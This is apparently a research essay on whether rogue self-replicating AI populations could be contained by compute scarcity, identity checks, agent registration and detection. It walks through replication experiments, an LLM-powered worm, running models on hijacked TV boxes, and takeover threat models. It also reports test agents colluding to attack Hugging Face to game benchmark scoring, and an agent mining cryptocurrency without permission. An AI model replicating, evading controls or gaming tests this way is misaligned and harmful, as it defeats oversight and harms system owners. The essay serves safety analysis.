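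Events have not matched the forecast so far. On October 9, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken out of their confinement and into other computers, but that full escape was still hypothetical. In mid-November, when the scenario has 100,000 copies at large, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) still described an internet takeover as something Amodei feared could happen. A real population might be hiding, but the scenario's population is visible enough to cause a brief public panic, and governments hurriedly assemble teams to fight it.

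The scenario was therefore wrong about at least the timing. That is little evidence for or against its account of access controls, because no large population of rogue AIs has yet tested them.

The scenario's numbers are more encouraging for defenders than its story is. If the population reaches a million in April 2027, it has grown tenfold in five months, doubling about every 45 days. That is net growth of around 1.5 percent a day, after subtracting the copies that defenders are already shutting down. Removing another 2 percent a day would have made the population shrink. The author also expected the size of the leading model to limit the population to a few million copies.

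### What moving costs the population

Most of the evidence that controls only buy time is evidence that they leak. SemiAnalysis documented poor security, a LessWrong commenter rented machines without a KYC check, and the gaps in US law are public record. The view also depends on two forecasts, that future models will get past most checks and that defenders won't keep up. The conclusion doesn't follow without the second forecast, because a leaky control can still keep a rogue AI from spreading as fast as defenders remove it.

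Displacement can slow growth considerably, because the hardware that remains available may be worse. The provider that delivered an H100 in 25 seconds also kept dropping connections. Its ordering system then failed so completely that SemiAnalysis could not create or reach any machines. Copies forced onto a provider like that would lose work and spend time restarting, and some would disappear even if defenders did nothing.

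A higher price could slow growth even more. Segerie's condition for exponential growth was that an AI earn at least as much as its chips cost. Suppose a copy earns $3 from each hour of chip time and pays $2 for it. The remaining $1 buys half an hour of chip time for a new copy. If the checks push the AI to a seller who charges $2.50, the remaining 50 cents buys only a fifth of an hour. A 25 percent rise in price has cut growth by 60 percent, and at $3 growth stops. Sellers willing to skip the checks might well charge extra for the legal risk, although competition among them would hold the price down.

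None of this affects copies that steal their hardware. They risk exposure instead, because the owner of a hijacked machine is paying for it and may check why it is busy. Much then depends on security at the neoclouds. Sutskever's warning included the advice that neoclouds should substantially strengthen their cybersecurity and that companies with strong security models should help them. That advice makes sense only if defenders can make machines much harder to hijack.

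Partial coverage also constrains a population more as it grows. Suppose the hardware within reach could support 10 million copies, and controls close off nine-tenths of it. A few hundred copies need so little compute that they could still grow almost as fast as before, but the population could never exceed a million. Displacement is therefore a strong reason not to rely on controls to stop a young population, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can limit a large one.

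More capable models also help defenders. Providers can use them to find their own security flaws and spot suspicious accounts. In the example where a better model gets through 10 percent of the time, the population of rogue copies starts shrinking again if defenders raise removal from 7 to 11 percent a day. To do that, they would have to find the copies and keep finding them as the models changed.

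## The case that scarce compute is a lasting limit

A low enough ceiling on the compute rogue AIs can get would keep their population small even if defenders never got better at finding copies. People who expect such a ceiling think compute will stay scarce for rogue AIs mainly because the best models need so much of it and many lawful users want it. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on strict identity checks.

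### Who has the chips

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates such totals from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running.

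Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If those five companies kept copies of a rogue AI off their chips, the copies could not use most of the world's AI compute.

Paying customers also compete for the chips. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year. This was probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. For the copy in the earlier example, which earns $3 an hour, a rise in the chip price from $2 to $2.60 an hour would slow growth by more than two-thirds.

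The copy's earnings would probably fall too. Nobody will pay $3 for an old model's work if a newer one does it better for $2. A population of copies stuck with an old model would earn less each year, while customers with better models bid up the rent on chips. Once an hour of chip time earns less than it costs, the population can't grow by renting, however many chips exist. This is probably the best reason to expect a lasting limit, because the gap between earnings and rent worsens as lawful AI improves. It applies much less to copies that make money through fraud or extortion, and not at all to copies that steal their compute.

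Concentrated ownership of compute offers less protection than it seems to. The 29 percent of compute outside the five companies comes to nearly 6 million H100 equivalents. If each pair of those chips ran 20 copies of the 70-billion-weight model, together they could support 58 million copies. Other customers are using most of the chips, so the number of rogue copies is limited mainly by the fact that they would have to outbid those customers or evade the owners.

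### Life at the fringes of society

The LessWrong debate about eight-chip machines began with a broader argument from Richard Ngo about AIs of roughly human ability or slightly above. Ngo wrote that replicating AIs would have to live at the fringes of human society, "constantly fighting off the mitigations" that people used to find them and shut them down. They would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies were improving their models, with far less compute. Any that grew large enough to spend serious money would have to fool the police and everyone else who might notice. Ngo made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought could manage all this.

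Several replies questioned whether people would push rogue AI to the fringes. One commenter gave about a 60 percent chance that people would respond very cautiously and hunt down all autonomous AIs. The commenter knew of no law against autonomous AIs and thought that those behaving like small, honest companies might not provoke much of a campaign against them. Segerie agreed that any real defense would slow rogue AIs a lot, but doubted that governments would act before a disaster, since rules against rogue agents would also hinder useful ones.

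Ngo answered that it depends on scale. He argued that rogue AIs using millions of dollars of compute would in effect be large criminal organizations, which the authorities have many ways to catch. The 64 to 96 chips in Greenblatt's guess would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year, so even a few such sets would reach the scale Ngo had in mind. But plenty of startups spend that much on compute, so spending alone wouldn't expose a rogue AI.

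Wijk suggested that a rogue AI population could avoid attention by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived this way for a long time. But the cells would lose the advantages of size, because a few dozen scattered chips can run copies but can't train a competitive new model.

Greenblatt and Ngo disagreed most sharply about what would happen if the leading companies slowed down. Greenblatt worried that rogue AIs might then overtake them, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also restrict rogue AI. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought it might be considerably harder to cut off rogue agents completely than to slow down companies, whose human employees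 make them easier to track. The case for a lasting limit is therefore weaker if rogue AIs stay weak only because lawful AI keeps advancing, since a pause in lawful development would remove part of the protection unless governments also restricted rogue AIs' access to compute.

### The cost of training a successor

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, three times as many as running it, and the training text can amount to trillions of tokens. A rogue population with 1,000 H100s would need about six months to train a new 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, since each chip performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in a well-run training job. The same chips could otherwise run 10,000 copies. A population that doubles every 20 days would give up nine doublings in that time, and the new model might be no better than the old one.

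Competing with the leading companies would take far more compute. GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, although data on recent models are thin. At that pace, a hundredfold increase, to 10^27 operations, takes about three years. A run of that size would take 1,000 H100s almost 80 years, even if they were in one place with fast connections.

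OpenAI could do it in 17 days if it used all its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's compute had grown roughly fourfold in each of the previous two years. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. Renting 1.74 million H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $30 billion a year, which would be very hard to hide.

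A small rogue population could still grow faster than fourfold a year for a while. That rate means doubling every six months, whereas the populations in the earlier examples doubled in days or weeks when nobody removed them. The gap in compute therefore doesn't limit growth by itself, but it does show how far a population would have to grow before it could train a competitive model, and how conspicuous it would be by then.

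A rogue population might not need to train anything, though. Gedeon, Segerie's co-author, asked why AIs with good hacking skills couldn't simply steal the leading companies' progress. In the rogue version of *AI 2027*, the copies can't train new models and can improve themselves only by fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) and writing better scaffolding. Then the weights of a much stronger model leak, and most of the population quickly switches to it.

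Open-weight releases could have the same effect without any theft. Epoch AI says open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind the leading ones in quality. Each time a developer publishes a better model, a rogue population can download it for almost nothing, though it may need more chips to run it. Even if the leading companies have a thousand times more compute, training costs may keep rogue AI only about as far behind the frontier as open-weight models are.

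Gedeon thought the main question was whether a rogue population's abilities would level off or keep growing, and could imagine many cases in which they leveled off. Gedeon also thought know-your-customer (KYC) checks at every compute provider were quite feasible and would probably slow the early steps a lot. That delay might last if publicly available models stop improving, but if they keep improving, the population will too, even if it can't train anything itself.

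### Refusing agents that nobody has registered

Controls could also make compute scarcer on purpose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register of every AI agent that does anything of consequence, with each entry naming a person or company that answers for the agent. Before each transaction, the other party's software would check the agent's credential against the register and refuse to deal with an agent that has none. The paper compares this to registering companies, ships and cars, which doesn't prevent every harm but identifies someone responsible.

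Such a register would close some of the gaps in KYC checks. A rogue copy with stolen account details would still need its own credential each time it obtained compute, took payment or sold its work. The checks on payment and sales could matter more than the check on compute, because a copy with no income can't pay for compute anywhere.

Blycha and colleagues argue that the resources open to a replicating AI "shrink as the governed population grows", since each business that adopts the rule refuses unregistered agents. They acknowledge that registration would not stop an AI from breaking into a device or using its processor to run copies. Special security hardware could stop the AI from taking the device's credential and presenting it elsewhere, but only on devices that have such hardware.

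The proposal works best if registration is a condition of deployment from the start, because every unregistered agent that replicates adds to the number of agents outside the scheme. But agents are already in wide use. The nearest existing requirement that Blycha and colleagues describe, the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems, covers only a narrow class and does not check what a registered system does once it is running. It is still unclear how much harm the scheme would prevent in practice.

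A rogue AI could also recruit a human to register it. The recruit would then be legally responsible for whatever the AI did, which should deter many people. But someone who had sold their identity for a few thousand dollars, or who lived where the courts were weak, might take the risk.

### How fast the ceiling rises

The rogue version of *AI 2027* started out expecting larger effects, but came to the view that the size of the leading model would limit the population to "a few million instances at most".

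A rough calculation gives a similar number. If each set of 96 chips runs 200 copies of a very large model, a tenth of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide would support about 3.3 million copies, and a hundredth about 330,000. H100 equivalents measure how fast chips calculate, not how much memory they have, so the true figures could differ a good deal.

The trouble is that both parts of this calculation change quickly. The ceiling is the hardware within reach divided by the hardware that each copy needs:

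K = H / h

If the compute available to a rogue AI (H) doubles in a year, while the compute needed to run one copy at a fixed level of ability (h) falls to a third, the maximum number of copies it can run (K) rises sixfold. A limit of 100,000 copies would become 600,000 after one year and, if both trends continue, 3.6 million after two.

The supply of hardware has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026, although its spending projections also fit a rate closer to doubling.

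Estimates for the other side are weaker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is a 2.5-fold fall each year in training compute, but the ceiling depends on the compute needed to run a model. Developers who want a stronger model usually increase its size and its training text together, so training compute rises with the square of the size. A 2.5-fold saving in training compute would then shrink the model by a factor of only about 1.6.

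Small models may be improving faster than this suggests, because developers can train them for longer than the usual pattern implies. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect models with 30 billion weights or fewer to match the replication skills of a stronger open-weight model by the end of 2026. Some of these small models might run on household devices.

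The table shows how long the maximum size of a rogue AI population would take to grow from 10,000 copies to a million if the population could always access the same share of the world's compute.

| Growth in hardware per year | Fall in hardware needed per copy, per year | Rise in the ceiling per year | Time from 10,000 to 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
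| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.0 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 2.3 years |

If the ceiling would otherwise rise sixfold a year, defenders would have to cut the share of compute within reach sixfold every year to hold it steady, for example from 10 percent to 1.7 percent and then to 0.3 percent. Registration has the same problem. Raising its coverage from 90 to 99 percent of the world's compute would shrink the uncovered part tenfold, but sixfold annual growth in the ceiling would cancel that reduction in about 15 months.

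The leading companies' growing share of compute does little to change this. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold each year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80 percent, but the remaining fifth is some 60 times larger than all the compute outside the two companies at the start.

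Hardware can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers have no more market share to gain, their compute could keep growing fourfold only if that spending more than doubled every year. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown around the end of the decade is therefore quite possible. But even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and better software alone could raise the ceiling a hundredfold within ten years (first row of the table).

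### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

Two limits are easy to confuse here. A rogue population can remain far weaker than the leading companies while its own abilities keep growing. Pilz and colleagues explain why. The performance p that a developer gets from an investment i depends on how much computation the money buys (f_h) and on how well the training method uses that computation (f_a):

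p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let everyone get better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. The biggest investors therefore tend to reach each new ability first and keep their lead, while older abilities spread to almost everybody.

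This means that rogue AIs may stay behind the frontier, but any absolute limit on what they can do erodes. Ngo compared worrying about replicating AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons program while the United States and China raced to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would always be the smaller problem and would fall further behind. That is true, but North Korea still tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, six decades after the United States and under heavy pressure not to, and became able to destroy a city.

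Even the relative limit may fail for some skills. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader's advantage shrinks when an ability has a natural maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later progress hardly mattered and smaller developers could catch up. Renting a server or installing weights may be similar. Once a model can do these things almost every time, a better model can improve little on it, so a rogue population would match frontier models at the basic steps of replication.

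The skill needed to break into well-defended computers rises as defenders improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their best models to find security flaws before weaker models exploit them. Even if everyone's models were equally good, large developers could run many more copies. This is a strong reason to expect a lasting advantage where defenders use their models this way. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs the fix, and some of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested had not done so.

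### What a small share of compute could do

Five percent of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is a million, almost as many as Anthropic was using, though Wijk did not claim that rogue AI could get even that share. But even a thousandth of the chips in operation is about 16,000, enough to run 160,000 copies of the 70-billion-weight model. A hundredth could run 1.6 million copies, more than the danger level in the worked example.

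Whether a hundredth of the world's compute is enough for a takeover depends on the opposition. It looks weak if governments and companies use much of the rest, with better models, against the rogue AI. In a direct contest over computer networks, money or military power, the AI is limited by how much compute it has relative to its opponents, which favors the defenders.

Other kinds of harm don't require winning a contest. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker, since even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. Some useful biological tools also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues put the training of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10^20 operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in about three days.

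Laboratory work might be a bigger obstacle to such an attack than compute. In the rogue version of *AI 2027*, a terrorist group with a small cluster of copies still needs several months to develop a new pathogen, because its equipment is outdated and laboratory work is slow. If that is realistic, scarce compute would do little to prevent this kind of harm, and controls on laboratories and biological materials would do more.

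The defenders' advantage in a direct contest also depends on lawful AI staying on their side. Ngo was less worried about rogue copies than about the millions of AI systems, some possibly misaligned, that people would deliberately deploy for sensitive work, including improving AI itself. If a rogue population had 1 percent of the world's AI compute and the systems running on another 30 percent began to help it, defenders would face nearly a third of the total, most of it held by customers who had passed every check.

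## Does a rogue AI need a data center?

A shortage of data-center chips restricts only the copies of a rogue AI that need those chips. If a rogue AI could run on household devices, it would not need an account with a cloud provider, and most access controls would not apply to it. Researchers began testing this possibility in 2025 with the separate steps of replication. They then had AI agents carry out all the steps on computers with powerful chips, and in October 2026 they tried hardware as weak as a cheap television box.

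### From separate steps to a whole copy

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 201 tasks that measure the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks cover four areas: getting resources, taking weights off a server, starting copies on new compute, and keeping them running. The leading models of the time did well on many tasks that involved getting compute, such as navigating a cloud provider's ordering pages. They struggled to pass know-your-customer checks, start copies on the compute, and keep their access to it.

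The institute cautioned that even a model that passed every task might fail to complete the whole sequence, because errors compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 80 percent of the time completes all five in about a third of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time does so in 77 percent. Modest progress on each step can therefore make a model that usually fails to replicate succeed most of the time.

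In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported a test in which AI agents had to find a security flaw in another machine, break in, transfer the files needed to run a model, and start the model there. The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent within 12 months, and the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0 to 33 percent, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

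According to The Slop News, a small news site, Palisade asked the Claude and GPT models to install Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because the weights of Claude and GPT are secret. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights, and one with 27 billion weights succeeded 33 percent of the time.

The difference would matter in a longer chain. If Claude could install itself with an 81 percent chance of success each time, three steps in a row would succeed 53 percent of the time. But Claude installs Qwen on the machines it breaks into. If Qwen makes the next two attempts with a 33 percent chance of success each time, all three steps succeed only 9 percent of the time. A frontier model whose weights stay secure could start a rogue population, but the copies would have only the open-weight model's skills.

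Palisade also made the break-ins easy by planting the flaws. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, criticized the test environments for this. According to Live in the Future, another small site, Palisade told the agents to replicate, let them run commands without human review, and used target machines with graphics chips (GPUs) that could run a model. The GPUs matter most here, because most computers outside data centers can't run a capable model at a useful speed.

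### A worm that runs on stolen chips

In another experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight language model and let its copies spread for a week at a time. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and can infect only machines with the flaws those attacks exploit. This worm examined each machine it reached and worked out an attack for it.

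The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and everyday gadgets with a network connection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became known only after the model's training ended. Developers therefore can't make an open-weight model safe just by keeping known flaws out of its training text.

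The worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled, so breaking in was a bigger obstacle than installing the copy. If each run began with one infected machine, the total doubled about every 39 hours on average. Growth was probably faster early on, since the worm had fewer machines left to infect later in the week.

Infected machines with GPUs could run the model for copies of the worm elsewhere on the network, so machines too weak to run it still gave the worm more places to attack from. The worm therefore did not need a data center, but it did need to capture powerful GPUs. Those GPUs limited how much reasoning it could do, however many other machines it infected.

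Guan and colleagues point out that the worm uses no commercial AI service, so safety measures on those services are "structurally irrelevant" to it. Like any population that steals its compute, it also avoids identity checks and high chip prices. Data-center security still matters, because most of the GPU machines such a worm needs are in data centers.

The team deliberately made the network vulnerable and didn't try to hide the worm. Dividing a network into separate parts, canceling stolen passwords and fixing known flaws would all still block its path. The worm would probably spread more slowly through a well-run company's network, but the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much.

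### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, asked whether a replicating AI needs powerful chips. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). That was too little to run the model they wanted, a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4.

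They made the model fit in two ways, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). First, they quantized it, storing each weight in fewer bits with some loss of accuracy. For example, 26 billion weights take up 13 gigabytes at four bits each, instead of 52 at sixteen. Second, they split the weights into pieces and had each box run one piece.

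Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. This version of Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token, so a model of the same size that used all of them would probably have been slower.

That experiment tested only the hardware. In another, AI agents were given unfamiliar devices and had to install the software needed to run a model. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. It installed a different model, Llama 3.1, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

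When earlier copies of an agent left notes for later ones, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. In Crawley and Tanaka's version of the growth equation, that change alone would nearly double the growth rate. Advice from Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. Experience with a particular device may help more than general ability, or the small model may not have been able to make good use of the advice.

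The researchers also tested the whole sequence on a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. They planted an AI worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

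GLM-5.2 is far too large for the TV boxes. It has hundreds of billions of weights, according to *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* (Wright, 2026). A model with 500 billion weights, stored at four bits each, would fill the memory of 63 boxes. So in the experiments, one model could spread and another could run on very cheap hardware, but no model could do both. A true replicator has to do both, because the model it installs must be good enough to carry out the next installation.

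Saxton ran into the same problem at home with a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, run on a cheap single-board computer that controls household lights. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the TV boxes, and passed six of eight simple checks. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else, it tried to switch on an unlisted garage light. A version with 4 billion weights needed more memory than the board had to spare. Saxton concluded that compute is "no longer the hard part", which is true for a model that makes mistakes like this one, but memory is still a serious obstacle for a model skilled enough to replicate.

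That obstacle would shrink if models with 30 billion weights or fewer matched GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026, as Zhou and Freeman forecast from past rates of improvement. The Palisade test offers some support, because the Qwen model that copied itself in a third of its attempts had 27 billion weights. But the target machines had GPUs, so the test didn't measure whether a model could get a copy running on a TV box. The forecast's deadline is less than four weeks away, and a small model that met it would only have matched GLM-5.2 in a simplified test.

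### How fast copies could spread across cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such copies to double within days. Red Code gives their estimate of the time needed to prepare devices as 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-weight Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-weight Gemma. If each copy made one new copy in that time, the number of Gemma copies would double every three to six days.

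The Kimwolf botnet, which spread without AI, has already infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. A population that started with one copy and doubled every three to six days would fill them in 7 to 15 weeks if nobody removed any copies.

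But this assumes that the 71 to 150 hours cover a whole group of 15 boxes. If each box took that long and a copy had to prepare them one after another, doubling would take 44 to 94 days, and filling the two million boxes would take two to four years. The actual time may be closer to the fast estimate, because a copy that has set up one box could save the steps and repeat them quickly on boxes of the same type.

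The slow estimate would make defense much easier. If the population doubles every 44 days, defenders can shrink it by removing more than about 1.6 percent of it a day. If it doubles every three days, they would have to remove more than about 23 percent a day. Their ability to reach either rate on home devices depends on how well they can find the copies.

### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the claim that AI models can spread like worms without data centers. As Nolan reports, he wrote on X that the researchers' own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had explicitly told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed.

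The published caveats support most of his points. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that their results are an upper bound because they left the targets open, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Their title says only that models "may be capable" of replicating without a data center. In another test, on two networks joined by a gateway machine, the researchers handled both the break-ins and the installation of the model for the agents, according to Wright. Each test made a different part of replication easier, so none shows how often a model would succeed at all the parts together.

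The missing login weakens the study less than it seems to. Kimwolf's size shows that ordinary malware could get into millions of real TV boxes, and an AI worm could exploit the same weaknesses or enter boxes that malware had already compromised. The test leaves open whether a small model could break in on its own. Guan and colleagues' worm did so on a vulnerable network, but it had better hardware.

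Kurtzer's point about the instructions matters more for an AI that decides to spread by itself than for one that a person tells to spread. An experiment in which people give that instruction can't show that an agent would spread without it. A little evidence on that question comes from researchers linked to Alibaba, who said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. But a rogue population could also begin with a criminal who gives the instruction and then loses control of the copies, as has happened with ordinary worms.

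The strongest objection may be that researchers use the testing software to launch each agent and keep it running. Keeping copies running was one of the weak points found in RepliBench. On a real TV box, the worm would have to survive restarts, updates and owners who unplug it. The trials don't measure how long a copy would last under those conditions, so they can't show whether it would make more than one new copy before it disappeared.

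Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's program for paying researchers who report security flaws, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, Wright reports. Anthropic sells AI models and may benefit when people believe AI is powerful. But the findings include several failures that someone writing marketing would have left out, such as the small models' inability to complete the sequence and the useless advice from Anthropic's own model. Kurtzer and the researchers mostly agree on what happened in the tests but disagree about how strong a warning it justifies.

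### A million boxes and one server

Even a population that spread widely on household devices might not have much compute. A group of 15 boxes generating 0.39 tokens a second produces about 34,000 tokens a day. A million boxes would form about 67,000 such groups and produce about 2.2 billion tokens a day.

Even a very large botnet has little computing power compared with a data center. One the size of Kimwolf, with about 2 million hijacked devices, would have only about as much as 40 H100 chips, according to Stanciuc. One H100 therefore has the computing power of about 50,000 hijacked devices, and an ordinary server with eight H100s has that of about 400,000.

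| TV boxes | Copies of the 26-billion-weight model | Tokens per day | Same computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 34,000 | 0.0003 |
| 400,000 | 27,000 | 0.9 billion | 8 (one server) |
| 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 2.2 billion | 20 |
| 2,000,000 | 133,000 | 4.5 billion | 40 |

Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so one server with eight B200s has roughly the computing power of a million TV boxes. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting 20 H100s costs $960 a day, while buying a million of the boxes would cost $55 million.

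A comparison by tokens could favor the server even more. The Gemma model takes about 8 billion operations to produce each token, two for each of the 4 billion weights it uses. If an H100 generated text at only a tenth of the training speed given earlier, it would produce 5,000 tokens a second, and five or six chips would match the million boxes.

The calculation could also underestimate the boxes' total output. If each box ran its piece of the model and then waited for the others, the group could use the waiting time to work on several texts at once, and its daily output might be several times higher. But no single text would finish sooner, which may matter more for an agent because it works one action at a time. At 0.39 tokens a second, a task with 100 steps of 300 tokens would take 21 hours, not counting reading time. A model on data-center chips commonly writes 50 tokens a second and would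 finish in ten minutes.

This makes a simple count of copies misleading. The million boxes would hold 67,000 copies, but together they would write only as much as about 520 copies running at 50 tokens a second. The worked example's danger level of a million copies makes sense only if the copies are reasonably fast. For slow copies, the danger level would have to be much higher, at least for tasks where people or other AI systems respond in real time.

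Some harmful work doesn't depend on speed. A copy can take 13 minutes to write each fraudulent message, and at that rate 67,000 copies could write more than 7 million messages of 300 tokens a day. Botnets already send spam and overload websites without AI. A language model would add the ability to answer victims individually and to work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

TV boxes are also among the least powerful hardware outside data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has roughly a sixth of the speed of an H100 and 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole 26-billion-weight model. About 240 of these cards would match the computing power of Kimwolf's two million devices. Wijk's worry about untracked gaming cards therefore looks more serious than the worry about smart ovens. Household devices may also get better at this work, since Zhou and Freeman point out that a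 growing number contain small AI chips.

### Why large models are harder to hide

The experiments provide much less evidence about large models. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan. At four bits each, 5 trillion weights would fill the memory of 625 TV boxes. If the time per token grew in proportion to the number of boxes, each token would take almost two minutes and a 500-token answer about 15 hours.

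Reliability would be an even bigger problem. If each box were off or disconnected 1 percent of the time, all 15 boxes in a small group would be available together 86 percent of the time, but all 625 would be available together only 0.2 percent. Spare boxes with duplicate pieces of the model could replace the missing ones, but the population would have to find and hold many more devices for each copy.

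A stolen frontier model would therefore still need data-center chips, or at least a large collection of good gaming cards, to do much useful work. Identity checks, usage monitoring and the power to cut off access would still be useful against it. Small copies running on TV boxes are evidence that access controls can't cover every AI model, but they don't show that the controls would fail against the most capable ones.

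The protection depends on what a small model can do, and developers keep fitting more ability into fewer weights. If a 30-billion-weight model in 2028 has the skills of today's 5-trillion-weight models, the controls will no longer keep those skills off household hardware. They will still limit how many copies of the model can run fast. Matching a thousandth of the AI chips now in operation, about 16,000 H100s, would take some 800 million TV boxes.

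Small copies of a rogue AI make it harder to prevent a takeover rather than only delay it. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder for such copies to infect, but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". If Zhou and Freeman are right, access controls can't eliminate every copy, and the remaining way to prevent a takeover is to keep the surviving copies short of compute.

Copies on household devices could also become more dangerous by getting into a data center. They would be too slow to compete with a well-defended provider, but they could keep looking for one with poor security without paying rent. Breaking into a single eight-chip server would give them as much computing power as 400,000 more TV boxes. Some of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested had left known flaws open for years, long enough for even very slow copies to find them.

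## Can a rogue population be found and removed?

A copy that gets into a neglected server can keep running until somebody notices it, identifies it, and has the authority and means to switch it off. Defenders then have to remove every other copy, and any stored weights that could start a new one, to keep the population from growing back. Detection, shutdown and eradication involve different people and fail for different reasons. The best recent evidence is about detection, because in July 2026 two companies each had to discover that a large group of AI agents was loose in their systems.

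### How long the Hugging Face attack went unnoticed

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with some of its product safeguards switched off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

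The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except that Hugging Face announced its own discovery.

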